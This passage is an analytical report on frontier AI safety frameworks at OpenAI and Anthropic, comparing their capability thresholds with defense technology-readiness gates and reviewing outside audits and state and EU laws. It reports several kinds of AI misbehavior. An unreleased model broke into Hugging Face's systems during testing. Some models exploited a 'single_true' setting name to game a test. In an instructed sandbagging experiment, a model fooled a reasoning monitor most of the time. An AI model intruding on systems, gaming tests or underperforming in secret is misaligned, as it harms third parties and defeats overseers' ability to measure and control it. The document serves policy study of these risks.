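OpenAI still approaches the question through substitutes, mostly written tests of laboratory skill. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for four of them. OpenAI treated Astra, the model that reached Critical in cybersecurity, as High in biology.

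| Test | Indicative threshold for High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is a cautious upper limit, in which OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer. Otherwise, a model trained to refuse dangerous questions would get a low score on a test full of them, even if it could answer them. Astra passed three of the four thresholds with this adjustment and only two without it. The thresholds are based on the performance of human experts, most with doctorates, but the framework defines High capability in terms of help for novices. A model could outperform experts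 on written tests and still be unable to guide a beginner through an experiment. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies with people might eventually change its conclusion.

Astra reached High despite failing one test. GAO gives a group of technologies the lowest TRL among them because a weapon needs all of its parts. Rating a model by its weakest test result in the same way would be risky. It would make sense only if an attacker needed every tested skill and couldn't get the missing one from a textbook or a colleague.

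OpenAI also ran four tests for Critical in biology, which mostly involve predicting the results of unpublished experiments. Astra missed every threshold. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, where the threshold was 0.60. These thresholds are preliminary, and OpenAI based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Three of the four tests were new. OpenAI retired two older ones, partly because of flaws it had found. In one of these, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some versions of the model worked out that only one did, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true".

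### Cybersecurity: from High to Critical in seven months

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It again did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Its automated tests for this level included finding hidden data on a vulnerable system and exploiting publicly known flaws. OpenAI has since retired both tests because the newest models score too well for the results to be informative.

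The decision on Astra came after a security failure in the summer of 2026, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability. The release gate could not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not been monitoring all training and testing in which models used software tools.

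On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

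By September 1 the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The evidence included these tests:

- On a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, Astra scored 100 percent. The result may be inflated, because in one case the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and then recalled a different one from its training.
- OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
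- Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in. They supervised the work but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official release.
- In a similar test on a well-defended operating system, Astra gained full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

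The browser and operating-system tests resemble a TRL 6 demonstration because the model attacked real products in a laboratory. They leave little doubt that Astra is dangerous, but the definition of Critical refers to "many" well-defended systems, and how many that means is a matter of judgment. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI still chose the higher rating, although one would expect an assessor with a stake in the result to favor the lower one.

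The rating for self-improvement is harder for an outsider to assess. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI judged that Astra's results, including this one, fell short of High, which it defines as equivalent to giving every researcher a very good engineering assistant. That may be right, since debugging is only part of an engineer's work, but the lower rating also spared OpenAI from declaring that Astra had reached a formal threshold in a third category.

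### How OpenAI reopened the gate

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how work resumed. The company had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It restarted that run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place. It released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after first announcing that the model might be at Critical.

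The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company encrypted copies of the model, isolated risky work from the internet and began monitoring every use of Astra with software tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. But the two-week training pause was a response to the break-in, so the framework doesn't account for all of the delay.

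The evidence for the safeguards was also substantial. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI then searched for new tricks, found some that worked, and added protection against them. Four outside firms later found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. In a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did.

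OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch Astra reliably if the model tried to underperform in secret.

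Astra did this on instruction, which doesn't show that it held back on the tests for High and Critical. But a capability threshold works only if the model does its best on the tests, a problem engineers don't have when they test a laser. This most affects the lower ratings, in biology and self-improvement, because deliberate failure could make a rating too low but can't explain a successful break-in.

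The framework let OpenAI end the halt at Critical by specifying a sufficient standard, and OpenAI defined much of that standard in August while deciding what work could resume. It also seems to have released Astra before publishing the promised update to the framework. Its blog posts and system card describe the new safeguards in detail, but the public has no standard, written before the model was finished, for judging whether they were enough. By contrast, the Army could not redefine TRL 6 to suit Future Combat Systems in 2003, although the Defense Department still approved the program below that level.

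OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate protections for research, use inside the company and public release. Gates at all three stages would address the weakness that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets "critical capability levels", which correspond roughly to OpenAI's thresholds. The company also runs early-warning tests with lower alert levels, which are meant to give it time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and it responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. This resembles assessing a weapon program's technology well before its milestone, or NASA's early assessment of the technology for the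 Webb telescope. The alerts are useful only if abilities grow slowly enough between tests that a model doesn't pass both levels at once.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the policies of 12 developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and a reason for each score.

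The overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practices found among the 12.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
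| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides, who checks and what the public learns. Companies could copy much of this from other industries without new science. Yet 7 of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. In risk analysis, where some of the methods don't exist yet, even the combined best practices reach only 39 percent.

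Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. These findings match the main weaknesses of OpenAI's framework, which defines fairly specific capability levels but sets no measurable standard for safeguards.

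The scores measure what companies have promised, which can differ from what they do. For example, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra were much more detailed than its 2025 framework, and another company could ignore a policy that scored well. Stelling and colleagues also focused more on whether a commitment was present than on whether it was good, and their scoring required subjective judgment. Their criteria come from an earlier proposal that three of them co-wrote, and different criteria could produce a different ranking.

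A low percentage is also hard to interpret on its own. The benchmark draws on industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from, and nobody has shown that a company scoring 34 percent is safer than one scoring 18 percent. GAO could compare weapon programs' TRLs with their later overruns. AI frameworks have no such record yet, and building one would mean waiting for severe harms to occur.

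## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a threshold reached and a policy rewritten

OpenAI defined much of its standard for the Critical level only after building a model that reached it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to settle more of this in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first frontier AI safety framework and committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards under the policy in May 2025, when it could not rule out that a new model had reached a capability threshold. In February 2026, it limited its commitment to pause to two situations. Nine months later, it announced that it had met another threshold, and the policy did not require it to pause.

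### Safety levels and a commitment to pause

The 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which paired increasing levels of dangerous ability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2, and the next level was ASL-3. Anthropic would pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI.

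Anthropic also promised to prepare for a pause. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer quote a clause committing it to manage its plans and finances so that it could stop training, or hold back a finished model for a long time. They found no similar clause in four other companies' frameworks, and Anthropic later removed its own. A company that needs revenue from its next model can't easily afford to stop, so the clause had made Anthropic's promise to pause more credible. Army leaders, by contrast, wanted Future Combat Systems to be hard to stop, and meant early approval to create "irreversible momentum".

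Anthropic planned to test its models at least every three months, with a safety margin, so that none would pass a threshold unnoticed. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) to become dangerous. This margin proved hard to measure. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied on rough predictions in one domain because its methods couldn't give confident ones. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal.

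The second version of the policy, published the same month, allowed up to six months between full assessments and dropped the fixed margin. It also replaced tests specified in advance with an "affirmative case", a written argument that the model was far enough from each threshold. An outsider can more easily check whether a test score meets a pass mark than whether an argument is sound. But the new rule required stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that the model didn't need them, so missing evidence no longer favored release.

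### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

One ASL-3 threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes this definition in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had this ability, though it had not established that it did. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same day under ASL-2.

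Like OpenAI, Anthropic used indirect tests of whether a model helps novices make weapons. For an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR lists trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions. In a trial with Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders gave an average score of 25 percent to people who had only the internet and 63 percent to people who could also use the model without its safeguards, about 2.5 times as high. A better plan is still far from a working weapon, but Anthropic considered the result too close to its level of concern to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

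The policy left this judgment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. As with OpenAI's precautionary ratings, people who stood to gain from a lower rating chose the higher one.

Anthropic had described its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. To prevent misuse, it would control access to the model, screen requests and answers as they were produced, examine suspicious exchanges more closely afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions). To prevent theft, it would end employees' permanent access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and require a colleague's approval for temporary access. It would also plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

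Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company had to defend against, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic argues in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal the model.

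That argument is reasonable, but the change came at an awkward time. Removing a kind of attacker from a security standard makes the standard easier to meet, just as leaving out vibration would make the hypothetical missile-warning sensor's tests easier to pass. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's security would have met the old standard.

Anthropic later disclosed in a risk report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). This was less dangerous than an open release without filters, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. But the case shows that safeguards need checking after a model has passed the gate as well as before.

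### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It puts the most demanding requirements in the second group and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

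| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | A condition for training and release | A recommendation to the industry |
| Pause | Required if safeguards aren't ready | Required in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Help for novices with weapons | ASL-3 safeguards; covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Anthropic will maintain or improve ASL-3 safeguards; covers only chemical and biological weapons |
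| Help for expert teams with weapons | Safeguards beyond ASL-3 | ASL-3 safeguards for more uses; stronger security is a recommendation |
| Automated AI research | An affirmative case that Anthropic has dealt with the main risks of misalignment | Plans for security research, monitoring and alignment tests; the full safety argument is a recommendation |
| Future safeguards | Required standards | A public roadmap of goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
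| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all released models |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and an outside trust if the case for proceeding relies heavily on competitors' risks |

Most of the firm duties that remain are procedural. Anthropic must publish its Risk Reports, protect employees who report violations, and hire an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review doesn't cover whether Anthropic's decisions were good.

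Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead, meaning that it has built, or is about to build, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match their precautions before it goes further.

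Suppose three companies are about to build such a model, and Anthropic knows that one of the other two is careless. Anthropic has no lead and its competitors aren't all safe, so neither promise applies. Neither applies if Anthropic can't tell what the others are doing, either. OpenAI needs evidence about a competitor before it can relax its requirements, whereas Anthropic needs such evidence before its promise to delay takes effect.

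### The case for relaxing the commitment

Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the company that paused loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

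Anthropic also found its older lists of required controls too rigid and couldn't say in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. Two weeks before version 3.0, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

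GovAI liked that Anthropic was more honest in the new version about what a single company can do, but feared that other companies would use it to justify weakening their own policies. Weaker policies could have effects beyond the companies, because these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The old commitment was also less absolute than it sounded, since Anthropic could always amend the policy. But to proceed without the required safeguards, it would have had to change the text publicly first. Under version 3.0, it can usually proceed and explain its reasons in a Risk Report. Like Congress's 2024 change to the Milestone B rule, this gave decision makers more flexibility but removed a clear sign to outsiders that a project had passed without meeting the original standard.

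Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and version 3.4 rewrote the one for automated AI research.

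The weapons threshold in version 3.0 concerned teams of experts making weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Version 3.3 lowered the scale of harm to roughly that of the pandemic, but made the required ability more specific. A model now reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The first change makes the threshold easier to reach and the second probably makes it harder, so the net effect is unclear.

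### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

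No written threshold required this restriction. METR had listed cyber operations among the threats covered by version 2.2, but the table of thresholds in version 3.0 has no entry for hacking. OpenAI's framework has one, so a similar model there would have faced a formal test. Anthropic's executives separately judged that general release was too risky, and their decision was stricter than anything in the policy.

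On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This gate is more flexible than Milestone B because it limits help with risky requests without denying users the full model for harmless ones. It works only if the system can tell risky requests from harmless ones, which is difficult in security work because defenders and attackers often need to find the same flaws.

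Anthropic based its decision on Fable 5 partly on its written policy, which committed it to maintain its filters against biological and chemical weapons and to publish a risk analysis of any model significantly more capable than those already analyzed. But the policy set no standard for how well the safeguards had to block hacking. Anthropic again had to judge separately whether they were good enough for a general release, two months after it had judged a similar model too dangerous for one.

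These two cases support the view that a company can act cautiously without a fixed rule. But without a written condition for hacking, outsiders couldn't predict when Anthropic would restrict a model, or check whether it had met its own standard when it lifted the restriction.

### A threshold met by forecast

The threshold for automated AI research caused more trouble than any other. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps double the usual pace of progress.

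Anthropic illustrates the second route with a hypothetical baseline in which developers triple both the computing power they use and their training efficiency each year, for a combined 9-fold improvement. Doubling that pace means achieving two years of improvement, or 81-fold (9 × 9), in one year. Doubling each researcher's output might not be enough, because twice the work doesn't always bring twice the progress.

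Since July 2026, the threshold has also required that the trend seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic would therefore not consider the threshold met if AI did much of the research but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress were running out. It reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. It has acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something measurable.

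In its August report, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Measurements of the pace of AI research are probably too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking they had not.

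On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and did not claim that any current model had met it. Anthropic used forecasts to declare a danger before the evidence was complete, which was more cautious than the Army's use of forecasts to open a gate early for Future Combat Systems. Waiting for proof would have been risky, because results that show faster progress arrive after the research that produced them. However, Zinner notes that the public can't see enough of the forecasts to assess them.

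The policy attaches plans to this threshold, but reaching it does not by itself require a halt. Anthropic is supposed to pursue ambitious security research, test its models for misalignment, and record all critical AI development work, using AI to search the records for threats. It must also become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks that last goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early, after the company compared an automated system with several months of outside submissions. Public goals can evidently produce results, although Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

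Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the company's steps voluntary. He rejected a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing down and for laws that would limit the pace.

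The threshold may have influenced these decisions, but the written policy did not require them. A voluntary pause can protect people as well as a compulsory one while it lasts, but Anthropic can end this one without meeting any condition it published beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with several of Amodei's proposals for legislation but called the safety standard that Anthropic offers as a model for others "still woefully inadequate".

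### Whether the frameworks claim too much confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer published their essay in a series of personal views from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of highly advanced AI. They examined five companies' frameworks, including the March 2025 version of Anthropic's, and argued that the companies imply that they understand more than they do.

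They argue in part that companies treat a low test score as proof of safety, although a test shows only the minimum a model can do. If models deliberately underperformed, the tests would be least reliable for the most capable ones.

They also object that the frameworks cover only dangers someone has thought of. In its policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. Yet it left out highly persuasive AI because it did not understand that danger well enough. Poor understanding is a reason to be less confident that the risk is small. Collman and colleagues compare the problem to crossing a minefield, where avoiding the mines you can detect isn't enough.

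As a remedy, they propose that companies publish numbers for the total risk they expect to cause, the chance that tests miss a dangerous ability, the reliability of their safeguards, and the risk they are willing to accept. They point out that mature organizations such as NASA publish estimates of their risk of catastrophic failure. They accept that some numbers would be guesses, but think critics could then challenge the estimates and companies could update them.

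The best reply is that a company can allow for its own ignorance without putting a number on it. Anthropic did this when it applied safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger. A number can also create false confidence, as NASA's estimate of a 70 percent chance of success did for the Webb telescope. NASA at least had decades of earlier projects to learn from, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one.

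That reply answers the demand for numbers better than it answers the rest of the objection. Caution about uncertain test results protects people only from dangers that someone is testing for. Hacking is a mild example of this problem, because Anthropic knew about the danger, though it still had no threshold for it when Mythos Preview arrived. Its executives noticed in time because hacking ability is fairly easy to observe. An ability that a model could hide, or that nobody had thought to look for, would be harder to notice.

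In version 3.0, Anthropic conceded part of the argument by admitting that it can't guarantee its safeguards will hold against attackers who keep adapting, and by requiring itself to assess the overall level of risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on how its models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and on how abilities might change suddenly as models grow. But the report's main claims still describe risks in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", and one claim is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

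## Outside review and legal approval for frontier AI models

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's own employees decide whether to release a model. In late 2026, the two companies agreed to let outside assessors work in their offices, where they can see some of the evidence behind those decisions. Under the published terms, the assessors can criticize a model but cannot block its release. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to manage severe risks and report on them, but none requires approval before release. Members of the US Congress have made three proposals that would let the federal government block a dangerous model.

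### Reviewing the evidence after release

Until recently, an outside reviewer usually worked from documents that the company chose to share. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence for this inadequate. The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

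METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. The review therefore worked well as criticism, but it could not have served as a gate because the model was already on the market.

Testing a finished model just before release can also be too late. A company's own staff may use a model for months before the public does, and the danger during that time depends partly on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a pre-release test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in. It concludes that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

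### METR at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised such access in September 2026. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Its six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

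Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

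Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a less careful competitor do the same. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine them. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment where a second opinion would have been most useful. In a defense technology assessment, the official who makes the decision can read the evidence behind each rating. A government official with access to the full METR report could provide a similar check without publishing Anthropic's secrets.

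Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparably close ties to a client would generally have a conflict of interest.

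METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite these ties, over both the February report and the threshold for automated AI research. Its lack of authority is a harder objection to answer, because a bank supervisor's access and powers come from law, while METR's access depends on a promise by the company it is assessing.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. The details below come from their announcements and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes several of the agreements' terms.

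| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model saved during that run, and records of its behavior | Findings, after redaction |
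| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, excluding results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training | Researchers using Goodfire's own analysis tools | Some findings, although the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

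Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete public terms for an outside review. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of its report and can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

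The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so an assessor under these terms could have found similar behavior and been unable to report it publicly. However, Transluce will send an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The board can reverse a release decision, so this is the clearest way an assessor's finding could stop a model, but only if the board chooses to act.

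Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

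OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such delays are common in computer security, because publishing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. But a delay could postpone a report until after the model has been released.

Researchers told NPR (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that the embedded assessment program fell far short of Altman's promise. If Apollo's team hears from an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems nobody had thought to mention. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments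 have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can justify. The first covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The fourth requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. Transluce's six-week pilot seems closest to the first level. METR's work at Anthropic goes deeper and has no announced end date, but it is probably still far from the fourth level, because METR depends on Anthropic for access. Like a TRL, an assurance level describes the quality of the evidence, so a company could pass a first-level audit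 either because it is safe or because the auditors saw too little to find a problem.

### What existing laws require

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own risk management but gives the government ways to check their claims. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them.

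| Requirement | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Developers that sign the code give their framework to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary if needed |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to follow theirs, and the Act requires all covered developers to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Report to government | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life, plus regular summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents, plus a report on each new model under the code |
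| Obtain approval before release | No | No | No |

Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 makes a company's voluntary framework legally binding by letting California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to these duties. The law does not set a capability threshold or specify the safeguards a model needs, so a company that promises to pause can break the law by not pausing, but it could avoid most of that risk by writing only that it "may consider" a pause.

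A company can also change its promise. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause. The law allows such a change if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives outsiders a record of weakened commitments but doesn't prevent companies from weakening them.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to creating a gate. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have judged the risk first, but the state could have challenged that judgment in court. Amendments negotiated by Governor Kathy Hochul removed the prohibition and brought the act closer to California's.

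The EU has the strongest power to intervene. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies that sign the code commit to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, but they set their own criteria within the code's guidelines and don't have to wait for the AI Office to agree. The Commission's power is therefore more like a product recall than a Milestone B decision, which a program needs before it can enter engineering development.

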